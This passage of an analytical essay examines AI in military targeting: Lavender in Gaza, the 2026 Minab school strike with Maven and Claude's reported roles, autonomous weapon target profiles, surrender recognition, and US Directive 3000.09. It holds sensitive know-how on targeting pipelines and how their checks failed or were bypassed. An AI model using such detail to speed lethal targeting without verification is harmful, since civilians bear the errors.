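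Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap by turning mass bombardment into thousands of decisions that each looked legally defensible. GRIP more cautiously says the destruction might have been the same without AI. The cabinet story gives some support to both. It shows that the approval process limited the bombing, so a faster supply of names would have mattered, but also that the prime minister was ready to ignore the limit.

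No public record shows how many strikes began with a Lavender score. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Ben Daniel writes that Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000. These totals do not distinguish people the software wrongly marked from relatives, neighbours and militants, or from people who died in attacks that did not involve Lavender.

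### Bombing people at home

Even a perfectly accurate list would have prevented few civilian deaths if the army bombed the people on it at home. Suppose a strike kills everyone in a house, including a man on the list and five civilian relatives. If the list is 90% accurate, each such strike kills an average of 5.1 civilians, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the man is a civilian too. If the list were perfect, the average would be 5.0.

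"Where's Daddy?" could add another error if the man left between the alert and the attack, or if only his phone was at home. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target turned out to be absent. If, say, 90% of the marked men were militants and 80% were at home when the bomb fell, only 72% of strikes would hit a militant, and the other 28% would kill the people in the house for no military gain.

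Abraham's sources also said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks. The IDF says it weighs each strike individually and does not make such assessments "categorically". The Jerusalem Post reports that when the military sets a figure for acceptable civilian deaths, it never intends that figure as automatic approval.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that Abraham's own 2024 report described strikes as "subject to an examination of collateral damage". Matías Rott, an expert it interviewed, said that software can reduce the harm by comparing weapons and angles of attack. This is a fair objection to the claim that the army simply bombed whatever Lavender marked. But the examination estimated the harm to people around the target and, like the US casualty estimate, assumed that the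 target was a militant.

### The legal arguments

Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. Their title describes civilian harm as "pre-programmed", referring to how the program selects people by statistical likeness. Stop Killer Robots makes the related objection that Lavender reportedly ranked most of a population as potential targets, despite the presumption of civilian status.

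Another critique, in Articles of War, argues that setting up a system to bomb people in their homes, among relatives who are not fighting, may breach the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

The defence starts with the rule, which the IDF and the United States both hold, that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, so a junior militant asleep at home can be one. Schmitt stresses that Gospel's suggestions alone do not justify an attack, and that the military deals with proportionality and precautions at later stages. If people carry out those later checks properly, using software to suggest where to look is no more unlawful than using an informer's tip.

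That defence is sound for the procedure the military describes, but not for the one the officers described, in which the score was nearly all the evidence anyone considered. So the legal answer depends heavily on the disputed facts, and Wolf cautions that the +972 account may not show how Israel used the systems.

Wolf's argument holds whichever account is true. He argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, when a military decides which groups qualify as targets, chooses software rather than people to do the classifying, selects the features to classify by, classifies each person, and finds that person before the attack. A commander who counts rescue workers as militants has made a legal error before any officer sees a name, and an officer who uses the same definition will not correct it by checking for longer.

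This also explains why an average of 90% could not justify each strike. The law requires a judgement about the person under attack, and a list can be 90% right on average while the people just above its threshold are no more likely to be militants than not. Those people would fall short of the 80% mark that Schmitt and Schauss's formula set for the low-level fighter in the earlier example, even though the list's average is above it.

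Even without counting the relatives in the house, the formula requires more certainty when the target matters less. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that the army used unguided bombs on junior militants because it did not want to spend expensive ones on what an officer called "garbage targets". The IDF says the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. If the officer's description is accurate, the army needed the strongest evidence for these targets but reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking each one.

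## The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The target was a fixed building, so nobody had to infer a person's role from phone records, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender. An American intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building was a school.

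The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account of how the mistake happened comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The morning of the attack

Saturday is a school day in Iran. AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff called parents to pick up their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing.

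A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school's steps at about 11:16 and another hit the building less than a minute later. Airwars (2026), which collected survivors' accounts, also quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion. The second missile hit that area, and few of those sheltering there survived. Most witnesses described two missiles, but a spokesman for Iran's education ministry counted three. AP found damage to at least five buildings in the wider compound, which included a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

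Early death tolls were higher than later ones. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) attributes the highest, at least 175, to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations.

| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador, March | At least 175 | Most of them young children |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Some reports instead give 168 children and 14 adults |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus |
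| Airwars, updated October | 157 to 168 | 157 named people, including 123 children aged 13 or under |

The last two figures are the most reliable. The prosecutor's count followed DNA tests and lowered Iran's own total, even though the government had already made 168 a slogan. Airwars reached a similar number by checking names against independent sources.

President Trump at first blamed Iran and claimed that it also had Tomahawks. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that, according to munitions experts, neither Iran nor Israel has any. By 11 March, US military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In July, Trump conceded that a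 US mistake was "possible", but suggested that pictures of missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". He offered no evidence for this, and the case for US responsibility is strong.

### A school that used to be part of a base

The school building was once part of the Guard base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the base and the school, and a separate entrance for the school.

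By 2018, commercial satellite imagery showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings. It was one of more than 30 schools with the same name that served families close to the Guard and other state institutions. Some pupils were officers' children and others came from local families, but all were civilians.

The American record had therefore probably been correct at one time, and became wrong when the building's use changed.

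With a correct record, planners would have had to treat the school as a protected building close to a target. They could have chosen different weapons or aim points, or attacked at night when the classrooms were empty. The school would still have been at risk, because the base next door was a military objective.

### How the correction went missing

The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 was studying possible future targets in Iran. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a report by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, says that the analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database US forces use to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Other reviewers looked at the site several times in later years but did not correct the database either.

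That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering information by hand. Its planned replacement, MARS, is supposed to automate more of this with machine learning. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that MARS is years late, and that in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two of the tools analysts use to record what they see in imagery have never been connected to the target database.

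The military had dealt with old target records before. In the mid-2010s, some of its information on targets in Syria was 10 or 20 years out of date, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. Starting in 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the intelligence agencies spent more than a year collecting new images and other information on several thousand outdated targets there.

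The age of the imagery behind the Minab target is a common explanation for the mistake, but only a partial one. The pictures were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for around three years and the playground markings were already visible from space. If those dates are right, the pictures on file should have shown a school. Either nobody looked at them closely again, or reviewers saw a naval base because they expected one.

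A letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, released by Senator Kaine's office, complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Validation does not involve checking the facts in the file, so repeating it would have done little to reveal the mistake.

### The last chances to catch the error

The software US staff use to develop targets contained alerts about old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders received and bypassed warnings about the Iranian targets. According to Common Dreams, the warnings were that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, because commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

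If these sources are right, the commanders knew they were relying on old information, but not that one of the buildings was a school. An alert about a record's age shows only that something may have changed. If many Iranian records were equally old, the alert on this one would not have stood out. The alert was still a good reason to check the old records first, or to leave those sites for later in the war.

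Target vetting might also have exposed the error, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for formal vetting.

Reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the last day or two before an attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that if they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. But a reviewer who has only the old information has little reason to notice anything odd.

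It is unclear whether the casualty estimate used imagery from the previous 90 days, as the Joint Chiefs' procedure normally required. Even recent imagery might not have helped, because the estimate is based on the assumption that the target has been correctly identified.

The no-strike list was another safeguard, but Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that people there knew it was out of date.

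### What the Maven Smart System did

Central Command's staff use software called the Maven Smart System to organise targets and plan strikes. They can click on a site, drag it into a plan and compare ways of attacking it. The system can suggest targets and help rank the options by factors such as fuel and munitions. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also lists computer vision and generative AI among the system's functions. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

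Maven probably did not discover the Minab site. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the site would have been a deliberate target from a list the United States had built over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. If so, Maven's image detectors may have had nothing to do with this mistake. More likely, Maven took an existing record and helped staff put it into the first day's plan much faster than they could have by hand.

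Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to The Decoder, Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the strikes, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but removing it would have taken months.

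These descriptions may overlap, since a program that ranks 1,000 sites from an existing list could be said to have "suggested" them. None of them shows that Claude handled the Minab file. If Claude did summarise that file, an accurate summary would have repeated its description of the site as a naval base. To catch the error, Claude would have needed the analyst's note, a recent image or permission to search the internet.

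### Human error or reliance on AI

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images or had failed to put public information about the school into the target database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake because it can take in far more information. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof reached a similar view of who was responsible in the April 2026 Lawfare article *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

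In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the account. The officials cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, but also over-reliance on AI. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

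Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence supports. People wrote the record, failed to correct it and approved the attack. However, the March reports also went too far if they implied that software made no difference. Automation bias usually means accepting a machine's wrong answer, but staff at Minab seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the file. Similarly, the crew of the USS Gettysburg did not know that their identification equipment had failed, and drew conclusions from its lack of output.

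The September account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. If commanders received warnings about old intelligence, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to provide one. The warnings may have appeared in different software, or reached senior commanders but not the people preparing the targets. Only the inquiry's interviews are likely to settle this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The claim about the data is fair, because Palantir did not write the target record. Whether Maven should have detected the problem depends on what the Pentagon had asked for and what Palantir had told users the software could do. After the strike, the company added a function to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats this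 as close to an admission, but it is weak evidence of fault, because companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause. It does suggest that such a check was technically possible.

It is hard to know whether a slower process without Maven would have spared the school. Human reviewers had already passed the site several times when they were not under time pressure. But staff working by hand might have prepared far fewer targets for the first day, and the school might not have been among them.

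### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Attacking more targets produces more mistakes, even if each check is as good as before. If 1% of the records on a target list are dangerously out of date, a commander who attacks 50 sites from the list has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of hitting no sites with outdated records, while one who attacks 1,000 should expect to hit about ten.

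Speed can also make each check worse. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, so staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. The North Korean project suggests that properly refreshing 1,000 records would have taken months.

However, the military had kept the school on a list for years, so it could have done most of the checking long before the order. Even in the last few days, staff could have searched quickly for schools and hospitals, or first attacked the targets for which they had recent intelligence. Commanders presumably wanted to hit a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz before its boats could leave, but that was a reason to check the base early, and a search of public information might have taken only minutes.

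Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

### The cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian casualties. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the programme called for closer analysis of the risks before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's cuts removed about 90% of the staff, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Bryant said work on updating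 the no-strike lists also stopped.

*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. According to TribLIVE, the command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that the team had only one person but would not give another number.

A ten-minute internet search on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work. Ten people working eight hours a day could finish in just over two days, while one person would need about four working weeks.

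Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, though some of them had worked on it or lost colleagues to the cuts. The wrong entry also stayed in the target database from 2022 to 2025, while the programme existed. But Minab is the kind of case the programme was designed for. A team mapping civilians near the naval base would have had a good chance of finding the school next door, even if it never questioned the target record. The cuts did not cause the original error, but they probably removed one of the best remaining chances to notice it.

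### The inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

US forces assess a strike's results in up to three stages. Within a week of the Minab attack, the first two had indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab.

Cohen's sources thought leaders were avoiding embarrassment. A year earlier, the agency's assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims about their success, and its director later lost his job. A US official told Cohen instead that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. A general from outside Central Command led that inquiry and submitted it in April. The official said Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved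 several layers of possible mistakes.

That explanation was reasonable in the spring but became less convincing as the year went on. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold it until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). By comparison, it admitted its mistake in the 2021 Kabul strike in less than three weeks.

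Members of both parties have asked for more information about the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes one such demand in July. In March, more than 120 Democrats had asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime.

Without the report, the public does not know how many missiles hit the school, whether the target record named that building or the whole compound, who bypassed the warnings, how many other targets had the same warning, or what Maven displayed about the site. Even within the military, Cohen's sources said, Central Command shared what investigators learned from their interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could have used it.

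### What Central Command changed

Central Command has nevertheless changed how it checks targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of another Bloomberg report from September, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. The main ones would have had different effects at Minab:

| Change | Would it have caught the error? |
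|---|---|
| Maven re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies | Probably, if it could read the 2019 note or a recent image. If it had only the old record, there might have been no inconsistency to find. |
| Analysts receive more open-source information about civilian activity | Very probably, because business listings and commercial images showed a school. |
| Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets | Yes, if commanders allowed time for it. They had reportedly bypassed earlier warnings. |

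Using open-source information is the most promising change, because it comes from outside the records that contained the mistake. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing those records with services such as Google Maps. This would not find every school, since public maps can also be wrong, and an enemy might label a barracks as a clinic. But when the two sources conflicted, a person would have a specific discrepancy to check.

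More checking by AI will also produce false alarms. Suppose that ten of 1,000 target records are wrong, and that the software catches nine of them but also flags 10% of the 990 correct ones. Staff would have 108 flags to investigate, and only one in 12 would be right. That rate would be poor for choosing targets, but it is good for sparing them, because a false alarm usually takes a few hours to investigate, while failing to spot a school can kill more than a hundred people. Commanders in a hurry may get used to dismissing the flags, and better warnings will not help much if commanders can still ignore them for "expediency".

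Several officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence will lead to more deadly mistakes. Shabibi found that early use of Maven in Somalia brought no evident reduction in civilian harm, which is another reason for caution, although the software has since changed a great deal.

The reported changes also leave the target database largely unchanged. Maven cannot correct outdated entries there, so if it flags a building as a school, someone still has to make sure the correction gets into the official record, which is the step that failed in 2019.

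## Weapons that select their own targets, and the rules for them

Before missiles hit the school in Minab, people had put that site on a target list and approved the attack. With an autonomous weapon system, people decide what kind of thing the weapon may attack, where and for how long, but they don't choose the particular target. The weapon attacks whatever it finds that fits those limits.

### Target profiles

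A weapon that selects its own targets attacks when its sensors detect a particular set of conditions, which arms-control lawyers call a target profile. The ICRC has used the term since 2021 and stresses that the person who launches the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, has a narrow target profile. It searches an area for radar emissions and dives at the source. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, so most things that fit the profile are military. A broad profile, such as any shape that software classes as a vehicle or a person, fits many people and objects that it is unlawful to attack.

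| Target profile | What else could fit it |
|---|---|
| Emissions from an air-defence radar | A friendly battery's radar |
| An object flying towards a ship like a missile | A friendly jet coming in to land |
| A shape classed as a tank | A wreck, or a tank whose crew is surrendering |
| A shape classed as a vehicle | An ambulance or a family car |
| A shape classed as a person | Anyone |

Even the narrowest profile in the table can fail. In 2003, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery's radar because he mistook it for an enemy radar, and a weapon that reacted only to emissions could make the same mistake. A radar signal also contains no information about who is standing beside the radar.

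How well a profile works depends heavily on where people use it. Suppose a weapon recognises vehicles perfectly and attacks any it finds. On a stretch of desert with 40 army trucks and two civilian cars, 95% of its targets are military. On a road with the same 40 trucks and 160 civilian cars, only 20% are, even though the software still recognises every vehicle correctly. A commander who sends the weapon to the road is therefore making a targeting decision at least as important as anything the software does.

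### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators, often in the last moments before an attack. Developers responded with drones that can finish the attack alone. The operator finds a target on the video and marks it, and the drone keeps following it if the signal drops.

In a March 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Bondar described the drones then in use as only partly autonomous, with people still deciding what to attack. Ukraine's security service similarly said that during its June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes to aircraft the service had designated in advance.

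In these cases, a person chose the target and the machine completed the attack, but the person may lose the ability to call it off. If a truck's driver stops to pick up a family after the drone has lost its signal, the drone will probably continue the attack.

Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is thinner. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had, on a small scale, attacked targets they selected themselves. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both sources may be biased, since Saker sells drones and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Their claims are plausible, because software that can follow a truck marked by an operator is technically similar to software that can find one. But a drone's ability to select targets doesn't show that it did so in a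 particular attack, and video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether the drone or its operator selected the truck.

Military needs do not always favour autonomy. Both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot block, so operators can watch and change course until impact.

### The disputed Libyan case

Many articles date the first attack by an autonomous weapon to Libya in 2020. The claim comes from a UN panel of experts, which reported in March 2021 that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Turkish-made Kargu-2 among the weapons involved and called it a lethal autonomous weapon system. It said that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection.

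The panel did not describe any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or say that the drone had killed anybody. Its phrase "remotely engaged" could mean that operators were in control. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone attacks people without an operator's decision. Libya may have been the first case, but the published evidence does not establish that it was.

### Surrender

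Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. There is no fixed list of surrender gestures, and people may raise their hands, wave a shirt, drop a rifle, shout or walk slowly towards the enemy. Some of these actions are ambiguous, and a few fighters fake surrender in order to attack, which is a war crime if the attack kills or wounds someone.

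Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones. In 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone, and its operators dropped a written message telling him to follow the drone. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken prisoners using only flying drones and ground robots. In both cases, people watching through the cameras could interpret an unfamiliar gesture, answer it and wait to see what the soldier did next.

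A weapon with a simple target profile cannot recognise surrender. If it attacks anything shaped like a person, a man with his hands up fits the profile as well as a man with a rifle. Developers could train software to recognise common surrender gestures, but the weapon would also need a good enough view of the person, who would have to notice the weapon in time to make the gesture.

People also misjudge who is a threat. On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, who had escaped their captors. According to the Israeli military, the men came out of a building shirtless, one of them carrying a stick with a white cloth on it. A soldier felt threatened, shouted that they were terrorists and opened fire. Two of the men died at once, and the third fled back inside, wounded, and cried for help in Hebrew. The battalion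 commander ordered his troops to stop firing, but when the man came out again, soldiers shot him dead. The military's inquiry found that the soldiers had not heard the order over the noise of a tank.

The troops had other information. Five days earlier, soldiers had heard shouts in Hebrew from a building in the same district and had taken them for a Hamas trick. A drone had filmed signs on a nearby building asking for help for three hostages. The soldiers who fired saw men approaching but misunderstood what they wanted, an error of comprehension (level 2). As in Uruzgan, they could explain away evidence that the men were not a threat, because a white cloth and a cry in Hebrew could both be bait.

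A machine would not have panicked, and it might have recognised the cloth. But if its designers had also believed that Hamas routinely used such tricks, they could have programmed it to ignore every white cloth.

### Wounds, weapons and changed scenes

The law also protects fighters too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile, but they are harder to recognise because they may be unable to signal. From above, a man lying still could be unconscious, asleep, hiding or aiming a rifle. A soldier on the ground might hear him groan or see blood. The problem is worst just after a drone has hit a group of fighters, because any survivors are likely to be injured and a second drone with the same target profile would attack them again.

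Carrying a weapon does not reliably show that someone is a fighter. Farmers carry rifles against thieves, shopkeepers hire guards, and police officers are normally civilians. Captain Cowan, the lawyer who opposed the Uruzgan strike, thought a few rifles meant little in Afghanistan for this reason. A target profile of "person with a rifle" would be fairly accurate in a trench but very inaccurate in a market town. Even perfect rifle detection would not establish whether an armed villager was taking a direct part in hostilities, which depends on what the villager is doing and why.

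Finally, a scene can change after launch. If the attack would no longer be lawful, the attackers must call it off, but an operator can do so only while the link to the weapon works. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 1% chance that civilians will arrive at a place that was empty at launch. If the weapon strikes after five minutes, the chance that someone has arrived is about 5%. If it searches for an hour, the chance is about 45%.

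Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants states to limit how long and how widely such weapons may search and to keep them away from places where civilians are present. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because almost all of these problems are worse when the target is a person. A tank is rarely civilian and cannot be wounded, though its crew can still surrender.

### Arkin's argument

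Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case that machines could eventually do better than soldiers. In 2009 and 2010, he argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, even if it is destroyed as a result. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can quickly combine information from many sensors, and it need not make the error of "scenario fulfilment", which the Navy's inquiry blamed for false reports aboard the Vincennes. Arkin proposed a program called an ethical governor, which would block any attack that broke rules derived from the law of war and the mission's limits.

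Arkin did not claim that existing robots could do this. He supported a moratorium until machines could meet the modest standard of making fewer unlawful attacks than people do. He also had evidence that people do badly, from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey reply that the argument assumes someone has solved the recognition problem. An ethical governor can forbid attacks on people who are surrendering, but it relies on another part of the machine to detect surrender. If that part classifies a man with a white cloth as a fighter, the governor will correctly apply its rules to a false description, just as a lawyer can correctly apply the law to a target folder that contains errors.

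The reply does not refute Arkin's comparison, which is about rates of error. Suppose frightened soldiers wrongly shoot five of every 100 people who try to surrender. A machine without fear would do better only if it recognised more than 95 of the 100. Whether a real weapon can do that has to be tested. General progress in computer vision does not settle the question, because the images the weapon would have to interpret are poor and the people in them are often hiding or running.

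The more serious difficulty concerns the patience Arkin valued in a robot, which can wait and look again because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. The drones in Ukraine are cheap and disposable, but most can stay in the air only briefly and destroy themselves when they attack. A commander who wants results from such a drone has little reason to program it to fly home when the target is uncertain. A machine's lack of fear saves civilians only if people accept more risk to the machine.

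### Directive 3000.09

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012, sets the main US rules for these weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and that its standard of "appropriate" human judgement is deliberately flexible. A person can exercise that judgement beforehand by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and commentators often cite a nonexistent requirement for a human in the loop.

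In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive on autonomous weapons a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That misdescribes the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention.

Under these definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. A drone that follows a truck its operator has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that hunts for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

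Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials must check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the setting requires a new review. The directive exempts several kinds of system:

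- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

Defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review because a crew facing a dozen missiles cannot approve each shot. But the exemption seems to fit a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and a Patriot in that mode killed a US Navy pilot in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress of each waiver.

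Every weapon the directive covers, including the exempt ones, must go through realistic testing against opponents who adapt. Each weapon must complete attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Testers must also check later software changes.

This requirement is hard to meet for rare and varied events such as surrender. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks fewer than one in 1,000 surrendering people, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. If developers retrain the software, as companies did overnight when Maven could not recognise tanks in Ukrainian snow, they cannot assume that the old result still holds.

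Outsiders cannot tell how well these rules work. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. The Pentagon must now report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but it has not publicly confirmed that it is developing any lethal ones.

The directive also leaves out software that is not part of a weapon. A program like Maven or Lavender can influence thousands of attacks without going through the senior review, because a person authorises each attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could also bring much ordinary office software under weapons rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions instead.

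### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It does not specify which parts of the directive should change, so the Pentagon could comply by editing the text lightly or by making it much weaker.

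A yearly review makes some sense. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Horowitz was not very worried about the revision either, because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. Patriot's history gives some reason for doubt, because the Army cut its crews' training after the system's apparent success in 1991, even though those crews presumably wanted reliable weapons too.

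In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned whether the Pentagon could properly analyse the risks in 90 days and warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians (Gallego, 2026). He added that an allied country might restrict US access to its bases or airspace after such an incident, which would give an adversary a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

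Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of decision-support software, and how the Pentagon would guard against enemy manipulation. He also asked whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and which staff were working on civilian harm. The last question may be the hardest to answer because Hegseth has cut those staff. Gallego requested a reply by 26 June. About a week after writing, he told NOTUS that he had not received one.

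The deadline fell on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* still treated the update as unfinished. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress could learn of one before the public does.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. It wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

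### What the Senate proposed

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added its own rules for autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. If the bill became law, it would prevent a president from changing much of the 2023 policy by order.

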